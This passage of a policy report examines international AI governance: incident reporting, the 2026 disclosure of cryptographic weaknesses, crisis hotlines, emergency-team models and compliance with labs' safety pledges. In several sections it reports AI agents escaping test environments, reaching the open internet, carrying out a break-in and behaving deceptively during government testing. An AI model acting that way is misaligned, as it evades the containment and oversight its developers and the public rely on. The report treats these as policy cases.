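A legal duty to report can also help, if it covers the right events. California's frontier AI law gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law probably did not cover what OpenAI's team saw on 26 May, because it focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If it did, OpenAI should have told the state by 10 June, about a month before the break-in.

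Incidents can also occur during government testing. On 5 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had behaved deceptively and harmfully during testing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026). A reporting system that covered only companies would miss such incidents.

### Deciding whom to tell

OpenAI said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour and that it was developing a framework, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The November Paris Call did not set such a standard.

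The labs reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government first. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. They also told CAISI, the American testing institute, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

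Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not identify the affected algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Some companies also received briefings. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, confirmed that his firm had received one but said he could not share all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

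US agencies warned the public on 2 December. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and named no algorithms.

European Union governments seem to have received much less than Britain. According to Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian article relaying Politico's reporting, they complained that Washington had not given them full information, and some officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable facts. Most other countries probably knew even less, since few have closer intelligence ties to Washington than the large EU members do.

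Britain's advantage came from its membership in the Five Eyes, a standing intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that grew out of a 1946 agreement between American and British codebreakers. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reported that the five had already jointly warned in June that frontier AI would greatly strengthen hackers. Canada, Australia and New Zealand may have received the same briefing as Britain.

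A standing group on AI would not necessarily have helped the Europeans as much. CAISI, the EU and France already belonged to one, the network of testing institutes. Its members compare test methods, but membership gives them no right to one another's secrets. To pass on a classified finding, they would need security clearances, protected communications and the NSA's permission.

But they could agree in advance on a warning that leaves the secret out, such as advice to replace encryption on the most sensitive systems first, without waiting for the official deadline. EU members plan to finish moving critical infrastructure to newer encryption by the end of 2030. Four months' extra notice would add about 8 per cent to that four-year period, which is useful but not decisive. Britain, which knew more, has kept its deadline of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority systems. The extra months matter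 most for data that must stay secret for decades, because adversaries, according to the NSA, are already collecting encrypted files to read later.

Washington had good reason to tell few people, because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. A small group faced a similar problem in 2008, after the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Sixteen engineers met privately at Microsoft in March, and software makers released fixes together on 8 July. The details leaked 13 days later. The group kept the secret until the fixes were out, but it only had to wait for a software update, whereas replacing encryption across the internet takes years.

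The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries have not fixed. No public evidence suggests that this motive affected the December disclosure, but a government outside the circle cannot rule it out.

### Checking the report

Outside experts can check a claim quickly if they are allowed to see it. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against the newer kind of encryption. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the company had first shown the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel could then tell the public that such threats were still largely hypothetical, which required expertise and a copy of the paper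 but no legal power.

Nobody outside a small group could do the same for the weaknesses in current encryption. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, which carries some weight because he speaks for a second government with its own codebreakers. But Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked whether researchers would ever see the algorithms. Until they do, most governments have to take the word of the US and British governments.

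Outside checks also improved the record of the summer's incidents. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while preparing transcripts for METR, because its first search had relied on an AI agent that missed some of the transcripts.

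AI executives called for more detail within days of OpenAI's disclosure (Fortune, 2026), but the company's full report did not appear until late August. An informal body could shorten such a delay by keeping a list of approved investigators and a standard confidentiality agreement, so that investigators could start on the first day. The lab would still decide what to show them, unless a government could order it to hand over the records.

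### Agreeing on a response

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. It wanted any further work limited to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report.

VandeHei notes that it is unclear whether every lab complied. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the labs' joint statement suggested that they were still running tests. The labs argued in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

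The June export order, which gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply, produced a much clearer result. An informal body could hardly have agreed on a text in that time. But the order cut off hospitals and banks along with any attackers, and a group that included technical experts might have suggested something narrower.

A request from the NSA to pause may be closer to an order than it looks, because a lab that expects the agency to review its next model has a strong reason to agree. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. But neither a request nor an order from Washington would stop a Chinese lab from doing the same research.

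An informal body could help more with practical defence. During the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai after the safeguards on Anthropic's models failed to distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. Labs could prepare for such cases by giving registered emergency responders less restricted versions of their models. The Frontier Model Forum could keep the register, though the US government would probably have to approve any foreign responders on it.

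### Informing the public

The American warning on 2 December was confusing. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while its joint statement with two other agencies said they did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true of a weakness that nobody is exploiting yet, but a bank manager who read only one could easily have panicked or done nothing.

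Britain's message the next day closely matched the American one. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told people to be concerned but not alarmed, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The German cyber-security agency agreed there was no immediate and widespread threat but said further advances might force organisations to move much sooner than planned. Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* reports that the European Commission shared the concerns and announced no change to its timetable.

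This is the easiest task for an informal group. Its members could circulate a short text a day before publication so that they all describe the risk the same way and give the same advice. They would need no legal power or access to the underlying secret, but they would need some discipline about timing, which is hard to guarantee. The NSA, for example, published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

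### Back-channels and unanswered calls

In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues are skeptical of most AI diplomacy but argue that a crisis may make agreement possible. They suggest that governments prepare for a crisis by sharing information and building back-channels, which are discreet lines of communication outside formal negotiations.

The Chernobyl disaster is probably the best historical support for their view. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months governments had adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It helped that they already had a place to negotiate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the fallout had crossed many borders.

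A crisis can also drive governments apart. Covid-19 badly damaged relations between the United States and China. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and by then the United States was leaving the organisation.

The AI incidents of 2026 have had mixed effects on international cooperation so far. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits the Chatham House argument. But in December, the American government handled the cryptographic discovery with a few companies and at least one close ally. A country has less reason to bargain if a crisis gives it a secret advantage.

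A channel also fails if one side does not answer. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call, although the two militaries had shared a dedicated telephone link since 2008, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, the American ambassador also spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials.

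These were mostly political failures, which better communications equipment would not fix. A Chinese officer may not be free to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, and Beijing may think that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. The two governments set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

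Since 1988 the two countries have also run centres, staffed day and night, that exchange routine notices, such as those of planned missile launches. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. Because the staff already exchange messages routinely, nobody has to decide whether to open contact during a crisis.

An AI channel could copy this. Each side could send a short notice every week, even if it had nothing to report, and a duty officer could have standing permission to confirm receipt and answer a few fixed questions, such as whether a runaway agent came from that country's labs. Hugging Face waited about a week for an answer to that question, even though both companies had every reason to cooperate. An unexplained attack on a power grid would be far more dangerous if the victim suspected a foreign army.

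### What computer emergency teams built beforehand

Computer emergency response teams show how specialists can exchange warnings across borders without waiting for diplomats. The first started at Carnegie Mellon University in November 1988, after a student's self-copying program disabled thousands of machines. Others followed, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries.

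A new team needs existing members to sponsor it, and one of them checks how it handles sensitive information. Members meet at conferences and practise together, so a team in Tokyo that receives a warning from Helsinki at night often knows the person who sent it. They also label messages with a colour that shows how far the recipient may pass them on:

- red, for the named recipients only;
- amber, for people in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know;
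- green, for the wider security community;
- clear, for anyone.

A system like this would have suited the cryptographic weaknesses. The NSA could have marked the mathematics red and sent European agencies an amber notice about which systems to replace first. Testing institutes could build the trust this requires by first sharing reports of minor incidents, such as a model briefly reaching the internet without doing harm.

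Labs have less reason to be candid than most emergency teams. A team usually reports what an attacker did, while a lab that reports an escaped agent is admitting its own mistake. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said an ordinary cyber-security company that made errors like Anthropic's could face lawsuits and regulatory action. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA have generally avoided a penalty. NASA collects the reports, but pilots are protected because the aviation regulator agreed to waive its penalties. An informal AI body could also collect reports, but a government would have to offer the waiver.

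Trust between specialists also depends on relations between their governments. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended all Russian and Belarusian teams after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A Chinese AI lab could lose its place in a similar network during a dispute over chips or Taiwan, when a fast answer about a runaway agent might matter most.

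## Are informal promises kept, and would a formal institution do better?

Emergency teams learn quickly whether a colleague abroad has answered a warning, but it takes much longer to learn whether a lab has kept a promise about how it develops its models. Labs have made such promises to governments since 2023, and several groups of researchers have now checked whether the labs kept them.

Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let officials test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

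### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more detailed promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They ranged from OpenAI and Google to Samsung, China's Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies promised to:

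- assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- not develop or release a model at all if they could not do so.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit in February 2025. It could change its approach later if it explained why in public.

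Nine of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul had published a final framework when the Paris summit opened, and xAI had published a draft. Four more companies have joined since Seoul. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the 20 had frameworks by late 2025.

| Status in late 2025 | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
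| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge probably made little difference to them. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, which are based in three different countries, all published theirs in the eight days up to 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit began. That timing is hard to explain otherwise.

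Labs that missed the deadline, however, faced few consequences. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine labs. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the Paris summit. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026, apparently without being required to publish its overdue framework.

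Compliance looks worse under a stricter reading of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked whether the original 16 companies had met every component by the deadline and concluded that ten had not, including Meta and xAI. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

### How good are the frameworks?

A framework is useful to outsiders only if it makes clear what the lab will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the French non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. The median company scored 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per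 cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

| Area | Median | Best company | Score from copying the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The youth of the field explains only part of the gap. The standard is deliberately high, and the nuclear industry had decades to reach it, but a company that merely matched every promise already made by at least one rival would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median.

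Much of the weakness of these promises comes from their wording. Most companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing, and don't make clear who would decide. Several judge a model's danger relative to what competitors have already released. If every lab's models become more dangerous at about the same rate, these companies might never cross their own limits.

The scores have weaknesses too. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, so that result deserves some caution, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, and practice can differ. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. The draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones on hacking. The final version, published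 in August, no longer contained them.

### The promise to stop

The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was that they would not develop or release a model whose risks they could not control. Even at the end of 2025, not every framework included this promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

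Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause if its models reached the next level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, it revised its policy, replacing this trigger with a more flexible response. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. By July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

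The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the seven experts on its grading panel share its concerns. The panel may therefore grade more harshly than other experts would. This possible bias matters less for this finding, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

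Anthropic can argue that it kept to the Seoul text, which let companies change their approach if they gave reasons, as Anthropic did. But other labs and governments cannot rely on a promise that a company may rewrite when a competitor speeds up.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time, on identical terms that everyone could verify. Nobody has said what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the labs used to promise restraint whatever the others did, and now they offer it only if the others do the same. The new promise is more believable, but someone has to check that the labs comply.

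### The White House pledges

The pledges that companies made to President Biden's White House are older, and researchers have studied them more closely. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered the questions for each company, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

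On average, a company had documented 16 of the 30 items, or 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25 items and Apple worst with four. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security and withhold the details to avoid helping thieves, but the other five published useful information.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The second group had only two months less to comply, so the gap more likely arose because companies already doing most of what they promised were more willing to sign early.

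Some high scores mean very little. The average score for watermarking, which marks sound and images as made by AI, was 92 per cent, partly because companies whose models produce neither got full marks. Every company reported what its models could do, but this also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American testing institute examine their models.

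Even that point shows less than it seems to, because a company can have a channel to the government without any rule about when to use it. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone outside the company of a serious incident. The institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June, about a week after a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet.

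### The G7's record

The G7 has tried to make companies' promises easier to compare. Its Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's chairmanship in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, a formal treaty organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a scheme in which companies answer standard questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. The G7 has no staff of its own, so it used the OECD's secretariat to do the follow-up.

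Participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework stalled after the first round. That round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by an American advocacy group, still showed 25 in May 2026. Of the nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported. Three of the other six are Chinese and so outside the G7, but Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries.

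The OECD introduced a simpler version in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations promised to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The list in OECD (2026) also includes a Paris transport company and a preparatory school. Broad participation may help smaller organisations improve, but the number of reports will be a poor measure of frontier safety unless the labs that build the strongest models also submit them.

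Governments' own promises at G7 summits have a longer record. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks some of the commitments from each summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for failure. Converted to a percentage, the average score over the years is around 75 per cent. Partial compliance counts as 50 per cent, so this does not mean that members fully kept three promises in four. A group that fully kept half its promises and partly kept the rest would get the same score.

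Older research by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels was less favorable. It scored the economic and energy promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989 at about 0.3, where 1 meant full delivery. Members did well on trade and energy and badly on inflation and exchange rates, which governments only partly control. The Toronto researchers give credit for steps a government takes, such as passing a law or spending money, while the economists looked more at whether the promised result arrived. For AI, the Toronto method would give governments credit for setting up a testing institute, while under the economists' method the score would depend more on whether the models had become safer.

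### What a compliance score cannot show

None of these scores measures how much a promise changed behaviour. Suppose twelve labs pledge to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, and a year later ten are doing so, a compliance rate of 83 per cent. If eight of the ten ran the tests before they signed, the pledge can have prompted at most two to start. If a new law or a frightening incident came in the same year, the pledge may have prompted none.

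Comparing companies that signed the Seoul commitments with companies that didn't gives a little evidence about whether the pledge changed conduct. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, a D- and an F on safety frameworks. It gave the same two grades to Z.ai and Mistral, which had signed. Four companies are too few to settle the question, but the pledge made no visible difference for these two signatories. The rush of publications in February 2025 is better evidence that a pledge can change conduct, at least when it sets a date and calls for a product that everyone can see.

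A high score may also mean that a promise was easy to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in 1996 that states comply with most treaties largely because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. By this reasoning, a body whose members kept half of their difficult promises could achieve more than one whose members kept all of their easy ones.

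Promises and conduct can also move in opposite directions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A reviewer who scored only the written policy would have lowered the company's score and missed the delay.

### The case for a formal institution

The labs' own explanation for weakening their pledges is one of the better arguments for a formal institution. If stopping alone would put a lab at too great a disadvantage, someone has to make sure the others stop too, and voluntary summits have not managed this. The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted UN members to explore an institution that could make labs stop together, and António Guterres said it should build on existing international mechanisms, as the Hindustan Times reported.

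About 400 scientists have asked for an international body with a narrower job, setting standards for containing AI systems and dealing with incidents. Such a body may be easier to agree on than limits on what labs can build. After the break-ins of summer 2026, every lab has a reason to want test environments that work, and a shared containment standard would not stop any of them from releasing a product.

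CeSIA, the French safety group that said the Paris Call lacked enforcement, helped organise a September 2025 appeal for governments to agree on enforceable red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not done so.

The general evidence on treaties gives little reason to expect that one would have been kept any better. In 2022 the global health scholar Steven Hoffman and his colleagues reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve results. A formal AI institution that could only publish reports might therefore do no better than the summits.

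Two weapons treaties show the effect inspection can have. Both are legally binding, and they differ mainly in that only one provides for inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union helped to bring it into force and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has an organisation in The Hague with a permanent inspectorate, and by July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Inspection did not catch everything, as Syria hid part of its arsenal.

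An AI inspector would have a harder job than a chemical plant inspector. A chemical plant is difficult to move, while a lab can copy a model in hours, and it may take weeks of expert testing to find out what the model can do. The United States and China would also have to let foreigners into their most sensitive companies. The case for a formal institution is therefore strongest for things that inspectors could check without reading the model's weights, such as whether a test environment is closed off or whether a lab reported an incident on time.

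### The American objection

The United States has been the most consistent opponent of global oversight. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

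Helberg still saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyber-security, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not made a final decision. US actions since then mostly fit this distinction between global structures and cooperation on specific issues. In September, the United States rejected new global structures at the Security Council and agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents.

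The worry about rivals has some basis, because a body that includes every country gives China and Russia a say in rules for American companies. But if the United States stays out, other countries will write the standards, and American labs that sell abroad may have to follow them anyway. Supporters of a formal institution also need the United States to join, because most of the leading labs are American and the body would otherwise have no inspectors there.

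### Delay, weak rules and rigid thresholds

Other sceptics do not object to international rules in principle but doubt that a formal body could produce useful ones in time. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so a few reluctant military powers can block them. After ten years of meetings, the governments had agreed on some guiding principles but no binding rules. A lab that wanted to avoid regulation might therefore welcome moving talks on AI safety to such a forum.

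Requiring consensus also tends to weaken the agreements that pass, as it does at the summits. A treaty makes this worse in one way, because its weak terms are hard to replace.

Computing-power thresholds are a particular concern. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that such limits were likely to fail, because the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after three years a lab could train a model just below the threshold that was as capable as one that would originally have needed 27 times as much.

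The EU can lower its threshold without passing a new act, and treaties can allow for this too. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds every member after about six months, with no new ratification. An AI treaty could let members change its thresholds in the same way. But governments accepted this arrangement for chemicals that industry was learning to replace, and they would be more reluctant to let a foreign majority tighten limits on a technology they consider vital to their security.

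### The UN's Dialogue and Panel

Small groups avoid some of these delays by leaving most countries out. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration. Only the seven G7 members had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, had taken part in none. The New Delhi summit has since brought in many more governments, but they had to commit to very little.

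The UN General Assembly created a more inclusive alternative in August 2025. It has two parts:

- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to all 193 member states, with companies, researchers and campaigners also present. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities every year, and no more than two of them can come from the same country.

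Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel can make rules. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary that no government has to sign, and the Panel reports evidence without recommending policy. The Assembly also limited both to civilian uses of AI. These limits made them easier to accept, but not for the United States. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

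The Panel may be the more useful of the two for safety. A government with no AI experts of its own can use the Panel's reports to question a lab or a larger country instead of taking its word. But the Panel's members have no right to examine a model, so they depend largely on what labs and testing institutes publish. In 2026 the Panel could not have discovered the cryptographic weaknesses or the agents' escapes by itself.

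The Dialogue gives excluded countries a place to speak. This is useful even if nothing binding follows, because governments that have helped to discuss a rule are more likely to accept it later. But a meeting of 193 states cannot easily settle details such as how to log an agent's actions, and many of those states would rather talk about access to computing power. Small groups could draft the technical standards, and the UN could hear objections to them. To satisfy the excluded countries, the drafters would have to show them the text while it could still change.

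### Starting informally and hardening later

Many people in this debate want informal cooperation now and binding rules later. Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board and some advocacy groups hold versions of this view. One such group, the CAIDP, called the Hiroshima Process critical progress, then urged the G7 to turn its principles into enforceable law and to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

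The Seoul commitments show that informal promises can quickly become binding, though so far only in national or regional law. The labs' frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California passed its law in September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act, agree to give their frameworks to EU officials. Mistral has signed the code, so it may give EU officials the framework that it did not provide under the Seoul pledge.

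Legal deadlines also seem to have pushed companies that had already kept the pledge to explain themselves in more detail. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached in 2026. The laws did not stop four of them from weakening their promises to pause in the same months.

California's approach may encourage labs to write vaguer frameworks. If a state can fine a lab for breaking its own framework, the lab's lawyers have a reason to take out anything specific enough to break. A legislature can prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. That is harder internationally, because governments that want different things would have to agree on the minimum.

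Wang and colleagues, who favour this gradual route, want each voluntary promise to name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want promises to fit the company, since asking a firm that trains no models to protect its model weights achieves nothing. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they have done and whether they changed anything because of the pledge.

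Someone outside the company would still have to check the report. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that a reviewer grading a vague commitment must rely heavily on interpretation. The review is easier if the commitment is first turned into specific controls. A promise to protect model weights, for instance, could become a rule that only named employees may copy them and that the company must log every attempt. A reviewer can test that quickly, and a government can later write the same rule into law.

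Bailey wants points of intervention, and Brookings wants consequences for companies that ignore a standard. Both would also need national laws, as similar measures did for banks and medicines.

The main risk of starting informally is that the formal stage never comes. The companies that signed the White House pledges said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The pledges set no deadline for companies to report and included no agreement on what the government would do if the voluntary approach failed. To avoid the same result, an informal group could agree on a reporting deadline and a fallback plan at its first meeting, while its members still need one another's signatures.
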